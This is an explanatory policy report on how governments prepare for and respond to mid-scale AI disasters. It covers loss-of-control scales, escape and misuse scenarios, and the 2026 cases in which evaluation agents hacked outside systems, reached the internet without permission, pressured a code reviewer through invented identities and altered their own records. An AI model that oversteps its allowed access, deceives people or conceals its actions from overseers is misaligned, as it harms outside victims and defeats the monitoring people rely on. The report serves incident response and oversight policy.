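# Government preparedness and incident response for mid-scale AI disasters

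## What counts as a mid-scale AI disaster and how governments prepare for emergencies

A mid-scale AI disaster is an event, caused or made possible by artificial intelligence (AI), that kills at least dozens of people or does billions of dollars of damage, but from which society and government recover. Smaller failures of AI products are a matter for companies, courts and ordinary regulators. A terminal catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, would leave no government to respond. In a mid-scale disaster, what a government does in the hours and months after the event can change how many people die and how far the harm spreads.

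Governments have long dealt with disasters of this size from other causes, such as earthquakes, epidemics and burst dams. They do so through emergency management, the practice of preparing for, responding to and recovering from events that overwhelm everyday services. Emergency plans have only recently begun to cover AI. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report left out AI-related risk, and they called for written plans, stated triggers for using them and regular drills. In February 2025, China's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

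### The lower and upper bounds

The lower bound used here comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities. They describe loss of life, injury or property damage at least as severe as in a major natural disaster, which they quantify as at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars. Both figures fit the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. They also fit the definition of "catastrophic risk" in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A threshold that fits both governments' rules is useful when an incident crosses borders.

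The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sets no numerical threshold for an AI disaster. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines one as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This is useful because a billion-dollar loss could ruin a small island state and barely affect the American economy. However, it works poorly as a measure of preparedness, because the same event might be a disaster in one country and a serious incident in a better-prepared one.

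The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) set separate thresholds for many of the hazards it covered. An earthquake, flood or hurricane counted as a "national-level event" if it caused at least $100 million in direct losses. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure qualified at one death or $100 million in losses, and a cyberattack on data only at $1 billion. The department did not convert deaths into dollars. It also counted only events with a distinct beginning and end, which excluded slow trends. The same criterion applies to a mid-scale AI disaster, because emergency plans are not suited to slow trends such as years of growing dependence on AI, even though these might do more harm than any blackout.

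For a government, the upper bound of a mid-scale disaster depends on whether recovery is possible, and no death toll can mark it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly distinguishes between catastrophic risks, from which humanity can recover, and existential risks, from which it cannot. Governments outlasted the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, whereas a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might take hold with far fewer deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency as different aspects of a future, which need not share a scale.

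*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which nobody is in charge of the AI any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Only the extremely costly cases need a response plan, because no response would work in the others. But Gruetzemacher argues that engineering done beforehand can turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. Examples are physical switches that let people cut power quickly and hardware that stops an autonomous machine from acting without cryptographic authorisation. If Gruetzemacher is right, the upper bound on mid-scale disasters depends partly on what governments have already built. Using recoverability as the bound also leaves a gap, since an event that destroyed most governments but let survivors rebuild a century later would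 be neither mid-scale nor terminal.

### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has made the most careful attempt to put such bounds on a scale, though only for loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, easily contained. A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions is a real case.
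- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

In the full report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) explain how they got there. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each on two axes: severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Both axes use economic cost as a stand-in, on a logarithmic scale:

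score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, with each tenfold rise adding about 6.8 points. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This is the Department of Homeland Security's highest economic threshold, $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The line between Bounded and Strict loss of control is existential catastrophe.

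Of the 12 scenarios, eight are Bounded, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. In one Bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports operate far more slowly. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues conclude that writers use "loss of control" to mean something larger than any AI failure seen by late 2025.

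This count covers scenarios that people have written about, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any of them is. They also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because it is so easy to assign a cost to. Because they use the same cost figure for both axes, their graph cannot distinguish a brief, very destructive event from a long one that is hard to end, a difference that matters a good deal to responders.

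Bounded loss of control is still the closest concept in the literature to a mid-scale AI disaster, but it excludes harm that people deliberately cause with AI that stays under their control. It also has no threshold for deaths, so an incident that killed sixty people and damaged little property could fall below Apollo's lower bound and still be a mid-scale disaster. Apollo's sample has no scenarios between that lower bound and about $30 billion, the cost of the least expensive of its 12 scenarios. If larger disasters are rarer, a government's first AI disaster would presumably fall in that range.

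### Four examples

In one scenario, attackers use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to find flaws in a regional power company's control software, then cut off power to several million people in winter. Some die because their homes are cold or their medical equipment fails. The Department of Homeland Security was already warning in 2011 that cyberattacks could cause power grids and financial systems to fail. Most of the response is familiar work, such as isolating the control systems, restarting the grid by hand, and finding the intruders. AI mainly makes such attacks faster and raises the chance of many in the same week.

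In an AI-assisted biological attack, a small group bypasses the safeguards of a publicly released model and uses its advice to make and release a pathogen. Wasil and colleagues built one of their three scenarios around this kind of misuse. The first sign might be patients arriving at hospitals days after the pathogen's release. Restricting the model at that point could prevent a second attack but would not help people already infected, so doctors and public health agencies would handle most of the response.

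*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model escapes by copying itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. Someone has to notice the escape, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal authority to order the machines shut off. The escape becomes a mid-scale disaster only if the model then does great damage, for example by sabotaging systems that people could use to stop it. Gruetzemacher warns that such a model might leave dormant copies on scattered devices.

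In the last example, which involves no attacker or rogue system, thousands of firms run trading and purchasing agents built on the same few models. A price shock causes the agents to bid against one another for electricity or cash faster than staff can intervene, and within an hour payments fail across the economy. Gruetzemacher describes this kind of runaway competition, which could exhaust energy supplies or the cash that markets depend on. Perset and Aranda count harm from interactions between AI systems as an incident even when no single system malfunctions. The natural remedy is a circuit breaker, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, but someone has to install it beforehand.

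### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency managers divide their work into phases, and China has written these phases into law. The National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)*, in force since 1 November 2024, has separate chapters on prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rehabilitation and reconstruction.

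American guides divide the cycle differently. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management* separates mitigation, which makes an emergency less likely or less damaging (such as buying flood insurance), from preparedness, which readies people to handle one (such as making an evacuation plan). Response and recovery follow, and warning has no phase of its own. The Chinese division, which includes a warning phase, seems to fit AI better. People notice an earthquake without instruments, but an escaped AI agent might run for weeks on rented machines while everything looks normal.

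The case of the escaped agent shows what each phase involves. During prevention and preparedness, the developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The government finds out whom to call at each large cloud company and rehearses the call.

Monitoring and warning means looking for problems before they cause harm. Developers test their models at set intervals for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves. Many companies already have frontier safety policies, which specify in advance which test results will trigger which safety measures. Zhang and colleagues think these policies could supply part of the first two phases. Wasil and colleagues would add regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency.

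Response begins with containment, which stops the incident from spreading, for instance by cutting the agent off from networks and computing power. Gruetzemacher also insists on threat neutralisation before anyone lifts the restrictions, because a surviving copy of the agent would otherwise start again. The measures can be very harmful. The most drastic in Gruetzemacher's scheme deliberately shut down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent something worse.

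Recovery covers repairing damaged services and, just as much, investigating what went wrong and changing the law in light of the findings. Gruetzemacher would judge it by its speed, but also by whether government carried on without interruption and whether society kept its freedom to choose its future. The findings also inform prevention, so the four phases form a loop.

### Plans, powers and capabilities

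A government can look well prepared in every phase and still fail because it has confused plans, powers and capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues write that a state must know, well before a crisis, "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise". A plan sets out who acts and in what order, and usually includes a trigger, the condition for putting the plan into use. A power is legal authority, such as the right to order a cloud company to cut off a customer. A capability is the practical ability to carry out an action.

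Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function applied to a target. For example, applying the function "contain" to the target "computing power" gives the capability to contain an AI system by controlling the computers it runs on. They use "capacity" to mean what a particular government actually has. A list of capabilities is therefore a list of requirements, and a country may meet few of them.

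Suppose the agent has escaped and officials know roughly where it is running. If they have a plan but no legal power, they call the cloud company, and its lawyers decline to act without an order. If they have the legal power but lack the technical capability, a minister signs the order, but nobody in government can tell which of several million machines it should cover. If they have the power and the technicians but no plan, they may lose a day while two agencies argue over which is in charge.

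Plans are the easiest of these to produce, so a plan alone is weak evidence of preparedness. American doctrine therefore rests on capabilities. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's training page *Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8)* describes national preparedness as having the "core capabilities" to prevent, protect against, mitigate, respond to and recover from the greatest threats. One capability can also serve several plans. For example, the ability to cut off rented computing power would help against both an escaped AI agent and criminals who run attack agents on rented machines.

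### Two views of how severe AI disasters will be

Capabilities cost money and take years to build, and how much they are worth depends on how often mid-scale disasters will happen.

On the continuous severity view, AI disasters, like earthquakes, come in all sizes, and larger ones are rarer. A country would then expect many small incidents, some mid-scale disasters and, with luck, nothing worse. Rare extreme events could still account for most of the total risk. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) studies conditions under which AI harms would follow a heavy-tailed distribution, where such events dominate.

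On the bimodal severity view, AI failures are mostly either minor or terminal. The usual argument is that an AI system capable of seizing control would give no sign of it until resistance was hopeless. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that early writing on AI safety often assumed things would move quickly from "seems fine" to "we lose", an assumption its author now finds weaker. The argument concerns systems that act against their operators and has little bearing on terrorists or criminals who use AI as a tool, so a person could hold the bimodal view about loss of control and the continuous view about misuse.

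Someone can also believe in a terminal danger without holding the bimodal view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) right on the first critical try. But he says they can learn something from earlier failures.

If the continuous view is right, governments will use their hotlines, shutdown orders and hospital reserves, probably more than once, and will learn something from each disaster that helps with the next. If the bimodal view is right, many of these measures may go unused until a disaster too severe for them to help, and legislators may never get the chance to pass a bill drafted for the aftermath. Money would then be better spent on prevention, on detecting the faint early signs of loss of control, and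 on the engineering that Gruetzemacher hopes can make an unrecoverable event recoverable.

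## How the AI containment failures of July and August 2026 were handled

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders' computer systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can hack, usually with its normal safeguards switched off, and the agents are supposed to attack only practice targets. Instead, some broke into real companies' systems and others tried to deceive real people.

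None of these incidents came close to a mid-scale disaster. The published accounts mention no deaths and no losses near a billion dollars, so all four would presumably count as Deviations on Apollo Research's scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental compromise of control). The incidents therefore tested how fast people notice, stop and report an AI failure, but not whether a government can treat casualties, restore a power grid or use emergency powers.

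Most of the dates below come from the organisations' own incident reports. Meta had published little by 7 August, when a US senator wrote to ask for a timeline.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Security Institute (UK) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked outsiders | 11–13 July (Hugging Face) | From April | 25–28 July | Not public |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | The institute, 28 July | Irregular, an outside tester |
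| Tests stopped | 19 July, from about 5½ hours after an alert | 23 July, the day the search began | 28 July, within an hour of an alert | Not public |
| Victims learned | Hugging Face already knew, but learned the source on 20 July | 27 July (two of the three) | By 4 August | Not public |
| A government learned | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | No notice mentioned | 28 July | Not public |
| The public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August |

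### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the weekend of 11 July, AI agents ran code on its servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with distinguishing the intrusion from routine activity. Staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, although they still did not know whose model was behind it.

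Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, ran it on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident. Government technicians could run into the same refusals unless they have arranged access beforehand. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for defenders, but the attack was over by then.

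OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch its agents. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

- Late May: an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. They took it offline and repaired some of its flaws.
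- 7 July: the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 17 July: having learned of Hugging Face's incident, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- 19 July: another alert led responders to the agents, and they began stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and told the company that its agents were probably responsible.
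- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a worried customer about a break-in that its own agents had committed. Its monitoring had raised alerts twice before the attack, but apparently no firm rule required staff to stop the test. The leaders who handled the July outage also did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May.

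OpenAI has since begun to write such triggers. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting troubling activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the duty to pause probably matters more than the earlier warning, because the test continued after an alert on 27 June.

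Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff reported that the whole family of models responsible was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Gruetzemacher's worry about dormant copies on scattered devices looks reasonable, given that a company needed ten days to find and shut down every version on its own machines.

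Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent with 14 other states. Axios relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents only after the FBI had heard about the attack (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI's first announcement said its own security team had discovered them. Both accounts can be right, because the team found the agents through an internal alert three days after Hugging Face had gone public. The two companies and the advisers they hired appear to have done all the containment, without an order from any agency.

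### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. All three happened in a test environment hosted by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The environment had a live internet connection by mistake, but Anthropic had told the agents that they were offline.

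The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, after a weekend, and published its account on 30 July. The account does not mention notifying any government agency. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything, although in the worst incident agents got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. If Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn whom its agents had attacked, and Anthropic might never have searched.

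The fastest containment came from a third party, a public software registry. One agent published a malicious package there, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automated security removed the package after roughly an hour, some time before Anthropic learned of the incident.

Anthropic's diagnosis also changed. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The difference matters to governments because sealing a test environment fixes the security problem but leaves the other two faults in every copy of the model. An official deciding in the first week whether to restrict the model would have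 had only the milder July account.

The company's remedies cover both kinds of fault. Before resuming its internal hacking tests, it installed a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep agents offline by default, confirm the isolation before each test and check that the task can be solved. Agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to succeed.

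### The UK institute's first hour

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools.

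According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person reviewing changes, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its isolated machines.

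AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day, AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the government's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. It told the public on 4 August.

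AISI needed no emergency power because it was shutting down its own tests on its own machines. It receives models under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to Country News. Those agreements presumably would not let it halt a test inside OpenAI. The one-hour response is therefore close to a best case, because a single organisation had the authority, technicians and controls needed to stop the tests.

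The hour is also measured only from the alert, by which time the misbehaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI's general security monitoring caught the traffic, and nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The institute acknowledges that it judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

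After a person publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, concludes that organisations should consider keeping independent logs that an agent cannot alter. Without such logs, a government inquiry might rely on records the agent had altered.

The Institute for Security and Technology judged AISI's report the most comprehensive of the early disclosures in form and rigour. The report came out a week after the alert. OpenAI took more than five weeks from its 19 July alert to publish a full technical report, though it had a much larger intrusion to reconstruct.

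### Meta and the shared tester

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Meta's case, and Meta then confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). In its confirmation on 5 August, Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, carried by The News, 2026). Meta had learned of this from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to a spokesperson cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

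Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta to ask when it had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether anyone at the company had been watching the test in real time (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She set a deadline of 7 September. Without those answers, nobody outside Meta could judge how quickly it had responded.

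Irregular had also hosted the tests in Anthropic's three incidents and in one that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. A government that wanted to find further cases quickly should have started with Irregular and its other customers. Anthropic told Irregular about the misconfiguration on 27 July, nine days before Meta's confirmation, and that warning may have led Irregular to find Meta's case.

### Letters, a subpoena and calls for compulsory reporting

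OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the company's own incident a "warning shot". MeriTalk reported that Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, described the attack as a turning point for cybersecurity. In Britain, AISI's incident report urged organisations to get the security basics right, treat outside code with caution and join the National Cyber Security Centre's free early-warning service.

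American politicians responded mostly by writing letters. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic. They wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. The OpenAI letter, which Representative Casar's office (2026) released, also asked for the logs and called for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal safety rules. None of these letters legally obliged a company to answer.

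State officials had firmer legal authority, though it came from laws written for other purposes. On 3 August the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They also demanded that it stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack, but OpenAI had blocked that test two weeks earlier. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, announced a subpoena on 24 August. The subpoena was compulsory, but it came more than five weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Such powers help a state establish blame, but they would have been far too slow to contain an agent that was still attacking.

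Officials relied largely on what the companies chose to publish, because reporting laws were of little help. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) found no federal duty to report such an incident and thought this one probably fell below the thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York laws.

On the day Alabama announced its subpoena, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a public discussion of the failures. CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) lists Congressman Suhas Subramanyam as the keynote speaker and Hugging Face policy manager Ian Reynolds as the technical presenter. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US law and policy, sat on the panel. In a statement that LawAI (2026) published, Arnold said companies' voluntary reports "have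 proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting backed by a power to investigate, more visibility into the models that companies use internally, and well-defined government response capabilities before the next major incident.

The summer's events mostly support Arnold. Meta confirmed its case after a news report. OpenAI left the alerts of 27 June and 5 July out of its first announcement and described them in its report of 26 August. Members of Congress who wrote in the meantime did not know what to ask about them. Outside review also depended on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI engaged two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that METR would answer a specific set of questions rather than conduct a full root-cause investigation.

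Voluntary disclosure was still useful. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's three incidents, and the technical report OpenAI eventually published was far more detailed than the state laws would have required. Covino and colleagues say those laws require little more than a summary even when they apply. A new duty to file a summary might therefore have added little, which is a reason to take the investigative power in Arnold's proposal at least as seriously as the reporting rule. Neither measure would have led to earlier discovery of Anthropic's April incident, because until late July the company and the victims it later contacted did not know there was anything to report.

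## How a government learns of an AI incident and grades its severity

In July 2026 the FBI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, probably had no legal duty to tell any government. Legislators have begun to pass laws that set out which incidents a developer must report, to which office and how soon, so that officials depend less on victims and goodwill. The official who receives a report must then judge how severe the incident is, often from a few lines written by a company that does not yet know much itself.

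### What a developer must report, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
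- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident a model must help to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.
- Developers lose control of a model, which causes death or injury.
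- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors in this way. The developer has until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, which may be the police instead of the Office.

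The Office must review the report and may forward it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 gives it no power to question the developer, examine the model or order anyone to stop. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, but only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law's closest thing to advance warning of an incident is a summary, normally sent every three months, in which these large developers must tell the Office what catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

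New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four kinds of incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul's early proposals would have extended the deadline to 15 days, as industry groups wanted.

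Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, also requires large developers to give the office the names of three contacts, so officials know whom to call about a worrying report. The office can write further rules, including on what developers must report after an incident.

Both states may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if one ever exists. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so its Office might hear of an incident only if the federal government passed the report on.

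The European Union has two separate reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of its AI Act, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which follows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, under the wording reproduced in Mishcon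 de Reya's *Article 73*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists recalling, withdrawing or banning the product among the possible measures.

Article 73 seems to be in force, but it is doubtful that it has any practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that appeared on EUR-Lex on 24 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

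However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, it is hard to tell whom Article 73 binds. Latvijas Banka still lists the Commission's guidance on incident reporting as a draft.

The EU's other duty, which matters more for a mid-scale disaster, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, frontier models) to report serious incidents. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious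 cybersecurity breaches (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A provider that does not sign the Code must show that it complies in some other way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 73 (EU) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
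| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers active in New York | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of these models |
| What | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including any death | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office |
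| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Depends on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Two days for critical infrastructure | Two days for critical infrastructure |
| What the recipient may do | Review and forward | Review, forward and write further rules | Recall, withdraw or ban; must act within seven days | Enforce the AI Act, with a role that the Omnibus widened, according to Orrick |

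Most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) lists this among the main reasons such rules miss incidents, and identifies deception under SB 53 as the only trigger that works without confirmed harm. Its example is stolen model weights, which it says California counts as an incident only after death, injury or property damage. In fact, SB 53's reporting chapter requires death or injury, and property damage appears only in the whistleblower chapter. If a criminal group copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft to California until the thieves or their customers hurt someone. In the EU, the theft would presumably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

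### Ortega's national security incident regime

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes a scheme for the United States that aims to make incident reports arrive earlier by tying them to what a developer promised before release.

1. **The safety case.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The top claim might be that it poses no serious cyber threat. A narrower claim beneath it might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit flaws. Evidence supports each claim, for example a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not.
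2. **The incident.** Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, whether or not it has done harm.
3. **Notice.** The developer tells a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, through a phone line or inbox that staff watch around the clock. It describes what happened, the effects so far and what it has done about them.
4. **Containment.** Where necessary, the agency coordinates the response, for instance by bringing together power companies and other agencies after an attack on the grid.
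5. **Investigation.** Once the danger has passed, the agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model to find the root cause. It can then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

Ortega illustrates this with a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to electricity grid staff. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would withstand jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so the discovery of this misuse weakens that claim. The developer phones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid operator. Investigators start work on day 20 and find that the criminal used a new jailbreak. The agency then requires all developers to test their models against similar attacks before release.

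The model for AI incident reporting is nuclear power, where operators report failures of safety equipment long before anyone is in danger. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a backup containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. Ortega argues that under the OECD's test, whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, a company's duty officer has to guess which events qualify. A company with a safety case has done much of that thinking before an incident occurs.

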